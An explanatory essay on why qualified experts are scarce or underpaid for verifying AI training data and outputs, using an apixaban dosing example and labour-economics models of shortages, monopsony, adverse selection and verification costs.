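# The shortage of domain experts for low-paid AI verification work, and its effect on human oversight

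## What experts are paid to check when AI models are trained and tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from large amounts of text and then from people's judgements of what they produce. Any careful reader can make some of those judgements, such as whether a reply is polite or answers the question, but others require years of study. In expert verification work, people with professional or academic training in a subject, called verifiers, are paid to judge, grade or correct AI outputs or test questions and answers. Many verifiers are contractors for data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, which recruit them and sell their judgements to AI developers.

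In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science journalist Horgan (2026) printed an email from Mercor inviting him to join a network whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade model output. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this kind of work to editing.

Human judgement enters at three points. In training, developers turn people's judgements into a signal that changes the model. Before release, they test the model on questions whose answer keys or grading criteria people have written. In use, a professional reads the output before acting on it, as when a physician checks a drafted reply to a patient. All three are forms of human-in-the-loop oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets a person's judgement correct an AI system. A physician who catches a wrong dose in a clinic protects one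 patient, while the same correction in training can change the answers every later user gets. An error in a test misleads the developer about what the model can safely do.

Checking AI output once a system is in use also depends on having enough people who can recognise mistakes. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports a worry that if AI takes over the routine work on which junior lawyers train, law firms may end up with lawyers who supervise AI output but lack the judgement to know when it is wrong.

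### One drug question and the work around it

Apixaban is a blood thinner that people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take to prevent strokes. The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day. US prescribing instructions halve it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having raised blood creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. Suppose someone asks a model about the dose for an 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kilograms and has healthy kidneys. He meets only the age condition, so he should take the full dose.

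The simplest task for a physician here is a preference comparison, which means judging which of two model answers is better. One answer is long and kindly worded, and recommends the half dose because of the man's age. The other is curt and gives the full dose. The physician picks the curt one. A reader without medical training might easily pick the longer one, and the record of the choice would look the same.

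A second task is to write the reference answer, the reply that the model should have given. Workers call this a "golden output" in Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Some also write out every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model can use the same steps on similar problems.

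Much of the newer work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points, used to grade answers that have no single correct form. Teachers have long marked essays this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires a rubric for AI to state its criteria in plain language, organise them, split them into independent units, and let different graders reach the same result on each unit. For the apixaban question, a physician might give most points for the correct dose, some for explaining why age alone is not a reason to lower it, and a few for saying what to do about a missed tablet.

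Rubrics can also subtract points. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's test of legal and financial reasoning, 182 professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, with weights from −10 to +10. Only someone who knows the US tax code would think to write one of the negative criteria, which penalises an answer for discussing a section of the code that has no bearing on the case.

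Developers often want questions that their current model gets wrong, because training on questions it already answers correctly improves it little. Dzieza's interviewees call these "stumpers". If the model answers the first apixaban question correctly, the physician might change the patient's weight to 130 pounds, just under 60 kilograms, so that he meets two conditions and needs the half dose, and then hide the weight in a page of notes. Such questions become harder to find as models improve. A linguist who told Dzieza about a year of steady rubric work had been submitting three or four a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one. Each usable question can therefore take more expert hours even when the vendor's rate stays the same.

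A second expert then checks the first expert's work. A reviewing physician might notice that the question never says why the man takes apixaban. The halving rule applies to atrial fibrillation and not to the treatment of a blood clot in the leg, so the answer key holds only under an assumption that the author left out. Corrections like this are routine. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test that NVIDIA built in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, reviewers marked 41.4% of the experts' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement after a second expert had already reviewed and edited each rubric, and found that an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This supports the criteria that were written, but it is weaker evidence that none are missing, because the independent expert marked each existing criterion as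 "agree" or "disagree" and did not write a fresh rubric to compare.

Each ProfBench task took its author 10 to 20 hours, so the 80 tasks took about 800 to 1,600 hours of professional work, not counting the reviewers' time.

### How judgements become a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked alternative replies from the model, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. Finally, the researchers adjusted the main model, over many rounds of trial and error, to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

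The reward model gives each reply a score, and a simple statistical formula estimates the probability that a person prefers reply B to reply A as 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A)). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when B leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If the physician and others like her keep preferring correct doses to kind words, replies with correct doses will score higher.

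This method lets a small amount of human work guide much more training. OpenAI's data included rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage ran on another 31,000 with no human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. Mistakes in the rankings therefore affect that later training too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference-based reward models also tend to learn surface features such as length and formatting. They would learn to do this from comparisons in which raters often preferred a long, kind but wrong answer.

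Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model, so people's choices stand in for one, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Lecture 8*, he adds that developers fall back on preferences when there is no right answer, as when judging which of two poems is better. The apixaban question does have a right answer, and a preference alone doesn't record the physician's reason for choosing it.

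Developers can do without the reward model when a computer can check the answer. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number matches the answer key. The model can then attempt a problem thousands of times without a person checking its work.

Rubrics extend this idea to answers that need several checks. In the version Gunjal and colleagues tested, an AI judge (a model that grades another model's output in place of a person) decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With a single criterion, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

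The weights matter a great deal. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a serious pitfall at 0.9. Suppose the apixaban rubric has one of each, in that order: the right dose, the explanation, the missed tablet, and a warning not to change the dose without asking the prescriber. An answer that gets only the dose wrong earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, while one that gets only the explanation wrong earns 0.76. A physician would put those two answers further apart, and it takes a physician to see that the weights need changing.

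### Why medicine, law and finance seldom offer an automatic check

Wang and colleagues start from the observation that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku. Competition mathematics and programming, and science questions with a single short answer, are also easier to check than to solve, but the list of such tasks is limited.

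Part of an answer to the apixaban question is hard for a program to check. A program can compare "5 mg twice a day" with an answer key, if a physician has set the key correctly. It cannot as easily tell whether the answer explained the rule in a way the patient would understand, or whether it should have asked about his other medicines first. Waiting to see what happens to the patient does not solve this, because a stroke or a bleed may come months later and have several causes.

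The correct answer to a legal question depends on the jurisdiction. PRBench, whose questions span 114 countries and dependencies, encouraged experts to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make grading less subjective. Some legal knowledge is also unwritten. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, that the right approach to many legal problems exists mainly in experts' heads. He has an interest in saying so because his company sells access to experts, but legal answer keys are difficult to write whether or not he is right.

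Finance work is hard to check automatically, even though it involves plenty of numbers. One ProfBench task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccination fund raised money on capital markets, whether it succeeded, and which other causes could copy it. A program could verify the past bond issues, but it has no answer key for which other causes could copy the fund.

With a rubric, experts write the grading criteria once instead of grading every answer. An AI judge can then apply the criteria cheaply. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full run of their test at about $12. Writing the criteria is still expensive. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and they call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Gunjal and colleagues had too few human-written rubrics in medicine and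 science, so they had a model draft rubrics from reference answers.

### What each party in the chain can see

People across the industry described a typical project to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is poor at chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until there is enough material for a batch, and then the project stops while the developer sees how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, perhaps from organic chemists only. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's cost estimate is now too low, and the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

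A developer can learn a lot about the experts its vendor hires if it chooses to. NVIDIA left recruitment and management to its vendor but tested each expert's knowledge before the work began, and Wang and colleagues could report the experts' degrees, years of experience and hours per task. The vendor knows who its client is but often knows little about the client's plans. A senior employee at one large vendor told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors, and that vendors do the same to contractors.

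Contractors see the least of the project they work on. They typically know it by a code name and the developer as "the client", and their agreements allow them to describe the work only in general terms. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes an older version of this arrangement, in which workers in Kenya did not know that Remotasks, the platform paying them, belonged to Scale AI.

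On ProfBench, reviewers went back and forth with the person who wrote the task, sometimes for several rounds. On one Mercor project that Dzieza describes, finished tasks instead went to reviewers at a later stage. A physician writing tasks for a project like that may never learn that a colleague found the gap in her apixaban question, and may leave the same gap in the next one. Secrecy also weakens her bargaining position, because she cannot show another vendor her work.

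### From crowdwork to specialists

The earliest work of this kind required patience more than credentials. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on people's choices, researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale's workers made the rest. The paper warned that if the people whose choices trained a model also grade it, high grades show that the model suits those people, not that their judgements capture what matters. Three years later, almost half the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a piece of writing, and another 11% asked for brainstorming.

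The limits of this approach were clear by about 2025. Dzieza describes an industry worry that general grading had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where automatic checks had allowed real progress. Developers began to pay professionals to write tests for fields that lacked them. Mercor, founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for experts. LIRNEasia, a research organisation in Sri Lanka, describes a similar shift at Handshake, a careers platform with ties to more than 1,500 universities.

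Pay rose unevenly. Vendors offer some bankers, lawyers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), while one large Mercor project paid $16. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the company's work is project-based and can pause or end at any time. LIRNEasia writes that today's AI data workers are often full-time employees with clear contracts, which may be true at some firms but does not describe Mercor.

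Older crowdwork practices help explain the lowest pay rates. Crowdwork platforms priced tasks by the worker's country. Scale AI also priced them by how many people were available and how quickly the client needed the data, according to former employees in Privacy International's account. Under that kind of pricing, a degree may not raise pay if enough people with degrees are available. It also costs vendors little to sign up more contractors than they need, and many of the people they recruit have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new holders of advanced degrees among the recruits, along with people who do this work alongside full-time jobs.

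The evidence for a shortage of experts is mixed. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to recruit people such as physicists with doctorates and industry experience, even though the hourly rate often exceeded what full-time jobs in those fields pay. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer with a graduate degree, applied for dozens of Mercor projects and got three. Both can be true, since a developer that needs cardiologists can't use surplus writers. It is unclear whether experts are scarce, or scarce only at the pay and on the terms that vendors offer. If too few cardiologists have hours to spare, better offers will mostly move the same people from one vendor to another. If there are enough and they are turning the work down, better pay or steadier terms should bring them in.

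## Economic theory: why qualified people refuse low-paid checking work

Economists say a job market has a shortage when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends on the wage. A vendor that needs 50 cardiologists may find only 10 at $40 an hour but more than 50 at $300, even though the number of cardiologists in the country is the same.

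Blank and Stigler (1957) distinguished this meaning of "shortage" from two others in *Demand and Supply*, a chapter of a study of American scientists and engineers. One is that a country has fewer engineers than some goal requires, such as fighting a major war. The other, which they thought most natural in a free market, is that demand grows faster than supply at recent salaries, which pushes salaries up. They therefore tested for a shortage by looking at pay. Relative to the average employee's earnings, engineers' salaries were about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929, so Blank and Stigler doubted that there was a shortage.

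Half a century later, economists Butz, Bloom and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, applied a similar test in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (2003). They found no sign of a shortage in data on earnings and unemployment. They argued that a shortage corrects itself only when it consists of unmet market demand, because rising pay then draws people into the field. If a nation merely has fewer scientists than its government would like, nothing pushes their pay up.

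### Why pay can lag behind demand

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, answered Blank and Stigler by pointing out that complaints about a lack of engineers had begun only after the Korean War, so a recent rise in engineers' pay mattered more than the long decline before it. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, found that later data supported Arrow and Capron, because engineers' relative pay rose from 1953 into the 1960s. There were too few aeronautical and electrical engineers, but plenty of civil and chemical ones.

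Arrow and Capron's explanation was a "dynamic shortage", in which employers with unfilled jobs raise pay slowly while demand keeps growing. Vacancies can then persist for years even though pay is rising steadily.

Arrow (1958) worked out the mathematics in a companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. He assumed that pay rises faster when more jobs are unfilled. For a single market, he found that the shortage grows towards e / (k × s), where e is the monthly growth in demand, k is how much employers raise pay each month for each unfilled hour of work, and s is how much a $1 rise in pay narrows the gap between demand and supply.

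Suppose each month AI developers want 100 more hours of cardiologists' time than the month before. Each extra dollar of hourly pay brings in 5 more hours and makes developers want 5 fewer, so s is 10. Vendors raise pay by $1 a month for every 50 unfilled hours, so k is 0.02. The shortage approaches 100 / (0.02 × 10), or 500 hours. Pay then rises by $10 a month but stays $50 below the rate that would fill every hour. If vendors reacted twice as fast, the shortage would halve but pay would still rise by $10 a month. If demand stopped growing, pay would catch up and the shortage would disappear.

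According to Folk, employers are slow to raise pay partly because they are often unsure what the right salary is, and partly because a company that pays below the going rate can still fill many of its vacancies and keep many of its experienced staff. Data vendors also estimate the cost of a project before the work starts, so raising the rate halfway through reduces their margin.

The theory applies only while demand keeps rising, which may not be true of a single speciality. A developer may want chemists for one batch and none for the next. Vendors can also set a new rate for each project, so they should adjust pay faster than a government department with fixed salary scales. A dynamic shortage therefore explains a few months of unfilled projects in a newly popular field better than it explains rates that stay low for years.

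### How long it takes to find more experts

Even if pay adjusted immediately, it would take years to produce more cardiologists, because their training in the United States lasts about ten years after college. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) describes a "cobweb" model of such professions. High pay attracts students, but demand may have changed by the time they graduate, so pay and enrolment rise and fall repeatedly. Petroleum engineering in the United States followed this pattern. Companies raised starting pay early in this century, and by 2015 there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06. Oil prices were falling by then, and there were more graduates than the industry was hiring.

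Demand from AI developers will do little to increase the number of doctors, because hardly anyone will study medicine in order to check a chatbot's answers. But vendors need only some of a doctor's hours, and a doctor can move a few hours a week from a clinic or from free time almost immediately. If a country had 20,000 cardiologists and one in a hundred gave five hours a week, developers would have 1,000 hours a week. Only 262 physicians worked on HealthBench.

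The number of trained people is a tighter limit in narrow fields. If only 40 people in the world can check a proof in some branch of mathematics, higher pay can buy more of their time but can't increase their number. Folk lists this limit separately, as a "limited pool of ability".

Arrow's paper also covers markets in which one kind of worker can partly replace another. Higher pay in one field draws people out of neighbouring fields, and pay eventually rises in those fields too, even where demand has not grown. A vendor that pays more for cardiologists may attract general physicians who know some cardiology, and then have to pay more for general physicians too.

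### The value of an expert's next best hour

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay they will accept for a given job. It depends largely on what else they could do with the time. A cardiologist who could work an extra clinic shift for $200 an hour gives up $200 for each hour she spends checking answers. She might accept somewhat less because she can do the checking at home in the evening, or because she finds it interesting. She might want more if the work is tedious, if it could end without notice, or if she dislikes its purpose. Mercor, for example, recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers to train AI systems to do their jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

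People with the same degree can have very different reservation wages. A cardiologist who is retired or between jobs may accept $60 an hour. Suppose that of 100 cardiologists who see an advertisement, 10 would accept $60, 30 would accept $120 and 70 would accept $200. A vendor that needs 30 of them would be 20 short at $60 and have no shortage at $120.

An expert's effective wage can be much lower than the advertised rate. It is her total pay divided by all the hours she spends, including unpaid ones. Suppose a vendor offers $60 an hour but pays for at most 3.5 hours per task. A physician spends 4 unpaid hours reading instructions and passing a test, then completes five tasks that take her 5 hours each. She earns $1,050 for 29 hours, or about $36 an hour.

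- Her pay is 5 × 3.5 × $60 = $1,050.
- Her time is 4 + (5 × 5) = 29 hours.
- Her effective wage is $1,050 / 29, or about $36 an hour.

The cap on paid hours costs her more than the onboarding does. Without the cap she would earn about $52 an hour, and without the onboarding $42. The onboarding matters more when a project is short. If this one had stopped after a single task, she would have earned $210 for 9 hours, or about $23 an hour. For five tasks on these terms to pay as well as a clinic shift at $200 an hour, the vendor would have to advertise about $331 an hour.

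Unpaid time is common on the platforms where less specialised people do this kind of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised $60 would become about $39. We can't infer from this how much unpaid time physicians or lawyers work, since a single long task and a string of short ones waste time in different ways.

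A fair comparison should also count the unpaid hours in the expert's other work. Many doctors finish their notes after the clinic closes, so a shift advertised at $200 an hour may pay only $160. The theory also assumes that people know the effective wage before they decide. A physician who sees "$60 an hour" cannot know that the tasks will take 5 hours each. She may accept, finish one batch and leave. The vendor could then recruit people easily but would keep losing those who had learned how to do the work.

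### When buyers cannot see quality

Low pay can also change who accepts the work. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw. Economists call this adverse selection.

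In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners will sell for any price above their car's quality, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars with a quality below 1 are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75 on average and refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

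The argument applies to expert verification work if developers cannot tell careful checking from careless checking, and if careful experts have higher reservation wages than careless ones. The apixaban example shows why the first condition is plausible, because a physician who knows the dosing rule and a reader who guesses can leave identical records. The second condition is less certain. A careful physician may well have better offers elsewhere, but a conscientious retired doctor might do excellent work for $40 an hour.

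A complete collapse of this market is unlikely. In Akerlof's model, cars go unsold because buyers value them at only one and a half times what owners do. If buyers valued them at least twice as much as owners, every car could sell at a price of 2. An expert's judgement can be worth many times its cost to a developer that reuses it throughout training. Partial damage is more plausible, and Folk describes it among engineers. An employer that pays below the going rate can still hire, but it gets weaker people. Because quality is hard to measure, the decline can go so far that higher pay alone can't reverse it.

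Akerlof also gave the main objection to applying his argument here. He listed institutions that help buyers judge quality, including guarantees, brand names, university degrees and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. Verifiers have degrees and licences, and developers can test them further, as NVIDIA did for ProfBench. These checks are good at keeping out people who have never studied medicine, but less good at detecting a qualified physician who is tired or hurrying to finish within the paid hours.

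Vendors could solve the rest of the problem if they knew which of their experts were careful. Akerlof observed that merchants who can identify and guarantee good cars can profit from the gap between what sellers will accept and what buyers will pay. He also argued that brand names work because disappointed customers stop buying. A developer can also stop buying from a vendor over mistakes, but only if it notices them.

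### When a small payment is worse than none

An academic might write questions for an AI test in return for authorship of the resulting paper, but refuse the same work at $25 an hour. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) ran experiments that offer one possible explanation. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test similar to an IQ test. Every student received 60 shekels for taking part, and some were also offered money for each correct answer, with 40 students at each rate.

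| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected averaged 154, and pairs promised 10% averaged 219.

Gneezy and Rustichini think that pay changes how people see a task. The unpaid students did their best at something they had agreed to do. Those offered money compared it with the effort required, and 0.1 shekel was not worth much effort. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) say the students treated the payment rule as a signal of what the activity was for. Larger payments can have this effect too. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a professor given a smaller office might be less happy with an extra $200 a month as compensation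 than with no compensation at all.

Employers may not expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer their worker gave. Each student could pay the worker 0.1 shekel of that or nothing, and 46 chose to pay.

The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than the averages suggest. Students averaged 28.4 correct answers without extra pay and 23.1 with 0.1 shekel, but a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the payment made no difference. Much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of those paid 0.1 shekel got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of those without extra pay. Among the other students, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that 1 shekel worked better than 0.1 is much stronger.

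The effect matters here only if experts initially see the work as something other than a paid job. A researcher whom a colleague invites to contribute to a scientific test may see it that way, but someone who answers a vendor's advertisement is unlikely to. The experiments also measured how hard people tried after they had agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about who would refuse.

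A simpler explanation for the academic's choice is that authorship was the better offer. Ten hours at $25 an hour is $250, and a published paper may be worth far more than that to someone looking for a university post. If so, $25 an hour would be too low even if money had no effect on her motivation.

### How employers can hold pay down

In a perfectly competitive market, an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its workers. An employer that can pay less and still keep most of its workers has monopsony power. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured this power on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small payments for short tasks such as labelling images.

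Researchers analysed about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. If workers responded strongly to pay, better-paid batches should have filled much sooner. Difficult tasks may both pay more and take longer to fill, so the researchers used machine learning to predict pay and filling time from each batch's description, size and time limit. They then tested whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled sooner than predicted. Batches that paid 10% more filled only about 0.8% sooner. Three experiments in which researchers varied pay at random gave similar results.

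Economists express this as an elasticity of labour supply of about 0.1. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* explains that an employer facing that elasticity loses only 1% of its workers when it cuts pay by 10%. In the textbook model, an employer that cares only about profit and pays everyone the same rate will pay a fraction η / (1 + η) of what the work is worth to it, where η is the elasticity. It pays 80% of that value when the elasticity is 4, but only 9% when it is 0.1.

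Mechanical Turk is not a competitive market, even though it has many employers and all the tasks are posted in one place. Dube and colleagues think the most likely reason is that workers have personal preferences among tasks, so they do not switch for a slightly better rate. Comparing tasks also takes effort. Both reasons could apply to verifiers, who often work under secrecy agreements and cannot easily find out what another project is like before they join it.

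An employer with this power can complain of a shortage indefinitely. Suppose a vendor has 100 lawyers at $50 an hour and would need to pay $60 to attract 10 more. If it has to pay everyone the same, its hourly wage bill rises from $5,000 to $6,600, so each extra lawyer costs it $160 an hour. If the client pays $120 an hour for each lawyer, the vendor won't raise the lawyers' pay. It would still hire more lawyers at $50, so it can truthfully say that it can't find them.

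This depends on the vendor having to pay everyone the same rate. If it can offer the 10 new lawyers $60 and leave the others at $50, each new lawyer costs it only $60 and it will hire them. Vendors do set different rates for different projects, which weakens the argument but also lets them move people to a lower-paid project. Contractors told Forbes that Mercor had ended a project called Musen and offered them nearly identical work on another, Nova, for $5 an hour less, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor called the claims inaccurate, and its chief executive said the company had made clear that Musen was temporary. Even if the contractors are right, the pay cut might mean only that plenty of other people were willing to do the work at the lower rate.

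The largest doubt is whether an elasticity measured on short, simple tasks applies to professionals. Most cardiologists already have well-paid work. Few will consider a rate far below what they earn elsewhere, but many more may do so as the offer approaches it, which would make the elasticity much higher in that range. If the measured elasticity did apply, a vendor that doubled its pay would attract only about 7% more cardiologists, and higher pay would be a poor remedy for a shortage. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2021) studied an online market for knowledge workers and estimated that workers captured around 40% of the surplus from filled jobs, which is the combined gain to buyer and worker. That suggests skilled people have some bargaining power online, though the study was not about expert verification work.

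### Whether "shortage" only means an unwillingness to pay

Folk wrote that employers who complained that they couldn't find engineers were often unwilling to admit that their offers were unattractive. If an employer's maximum salary is below the market rate, he argued, then engineers are not worth their cost to that employer. By this reasoning, a developer that offers cardiologists $40 an hour and finds few takers does not face a shortage, because it has decided that their judgement isn't worth what their time costs.

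For large professions such as medicine and law, this objection is mostly right. Their members have hours available, and a high enough effective wage should attract some of them. The objection is less convincing for the narrowest specialities, where one developer's higher offer may only take an expert away from another developer. It also leaves out the people who use the model. A developer bases its maximum rate on what a correct answer is worth to the developer, and a patient who later receives the wrong dose has no say in that rate.

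American high schools had a similar shortage of mathematics teachers in the 1950s. Companies were bidding up the pay of people with mathematical training, but school systems paid all teachers on a single scale and could not offer mathematics teachers more. Folk calls this a "controlled price" shortage. The schools kept their mathematics classes running, but people without the training taught a substantial part of them.

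## Economic theory: when it pays to have an expert check an AI system

Even if enough experts would work for $300 an hour, a developer has to decide whether their checks are worth the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this decision in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks). They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking that work still takes experienced people's time. They therefore expect the economy's gains from AI to depend on how much of its output people can check.

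### What a check costs

Catalini and colleagues give the cost of a check as

c_H = w × t / S

where S is the verifier's experience, w is the pay that this experience commands, and t is the delay before an error would show. The delay may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile, or years for an investment in a start-up. It raises the cost because, in their view, a verifier is responsible for an output until its faults have had time to appear. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result. A cardiologist doesn't have to wait for a stroke to know that a dose was too low.

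Experienced people also charge more. Catalini and colleagues write their pay as w0 × S^ζ, where w0 is the pay of someone with one unit of experience and ζ (zeta) is how steeply pay rises with experience. Putting this into the first formula gives

c_H = (w0 × S^ζ) × t / S = w0 × t × S^(ζ−1)

If ζ is exactly 1, pay rises as fast as experience saves time, so every verifier costs the same per check. Now take a verifier with ten times as much experience as a colleague:

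- If ζ is 1.2, she earns about 15.8 times as much, and each check costs about 1.6 times as much.
- If ζ is 0.8, she earns about 6.3 times as much, and each check costs about 0.6 times as much.

Catalini and colleagues warn of a "verification cost disease" if ζ is above 1, because the best verifiers would then cost the most per check even though they work fastest.

### The verification budget

The verification budget is the most a developer or user is willing to spend to check one output. Whether anyone checks a piece of work depends on this budget and on whether AI can do the work more cheaply than a person.

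| | A check costs less than the budget | A check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | AI does the work and a person checks it | AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| A person is cheaper than AI | A person does the work and a check is affordable | A person does the work and a check is unaffordable |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks on the right then go from people to AI without any checking, entering what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone".

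How much a company will spend on expert checks depends on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a physician's check costs $15 per answer. One answer in 200 contains a serious error, which does $10,000 of harm on average, and the physician catches 80% of these errors. Each check prevents $40 of harm on average, so it is worth making. But if lawsuits and lost customers cost the company only a tenth of the harm, a check saves it $4 on average, and it will send the answers out unchecked. It would pay for the checks if it had to bear more than 37.5% of the harm.

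In Catalini and colleagues' model, liability, insurance requirements and the risk of a damaged reputation all raise the budget in the same way. The researchers add that one company's checking produces tools and precedents that help others, and that companies will check too little whenever they pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Some output should go unchecked, however. If the chatbot made a serious error in only one answer in 2,000, a $15 check would prevent $4 of harm on average. The budget in the model also falls as AI systems become more reliable. A company still needs good evidence that its chatbot's error rate is that low, and it may need experts to produce it.

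A larger gap in the model is that it assumes each check affects one output, while a judgement used in training can affect many. If a $150 correction improved 100,000 later answers, it would cost 0.15 cents per answer. Developers therefore have much more reason to pay experts for judgements used in training than clinics have to pay them to check every reply.

### Where the experts would go

Catalini and colleagues predict that experts will end up in fields where mistakes are expensive for the company that makes them, such as health care, financial services and defence. Elsewhere, companies would use AI without expert checks, particularly where the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear, as in corporate strategy. Even companies that hire experts would have them check only a sample of the output.

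They also expect the best-paid experts to concentrate in a few firms with enough money to guarantee AI output and pay for its failures. Catalini calls this business "liability as a service" in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*.

Data vendors recruit heavily in medicine, law and finance, as predicted. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because developers would want experts in those fields even without liability. The work is valuable, and computers can seldom check it.

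The blog post *Theory Slop*, drafted with AI help, objects that licensing already deals with much of the problem. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on their work and can lose their careers over it, so they have strong reasons not to skip the check. This is a fair point about licensed professionals, but the threat of punishment doesn't guarantee a good check. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, describes a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own review missed the mistakes, and opposing lawyers found them.

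Professional liability also falls mainly on the person who uses the AI system. A court may penalize a lawyer who files an invented citation, while the model's developer may lose only a customer. Licensing therefore gives law firms a reason to check AI output, but it leads developers to spend more on checking only if customers choose models for their accuracy or courts make developers pay for errors.

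### The checker's own incentives

Liability falls on companies and professionals, but the person doing the check may have little at stake. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and then choose how carefully to check the result. She weighs her effort against the value of success to her, which is lower than its value to her employer.

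In one of the paper's numerical examples, a worker gets 75% of tasks right and AI gets 65%. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to her, and 26 points more to her employer. Doing the task herself raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 points to her. Suppose she is so bad at spotting AI errors that checking is pointless. If the task takes 1.3 points of effort, she does it herself. If it takes 1.5, she hands it to AI and doesn't check, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

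A better AI system can lead to worse work. Suppose a worker counts the effort of doing a task as a loss of 1.8 points. If AI gets only 60% of tasks right, doing the task herself is worth 2.1 points to her, so she does it. Once AI reaches 65%, she hands the task to the AI, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Workers who are good at finding errors can do better with AI than without it, so the same system can improve one person's work and make another's worse.

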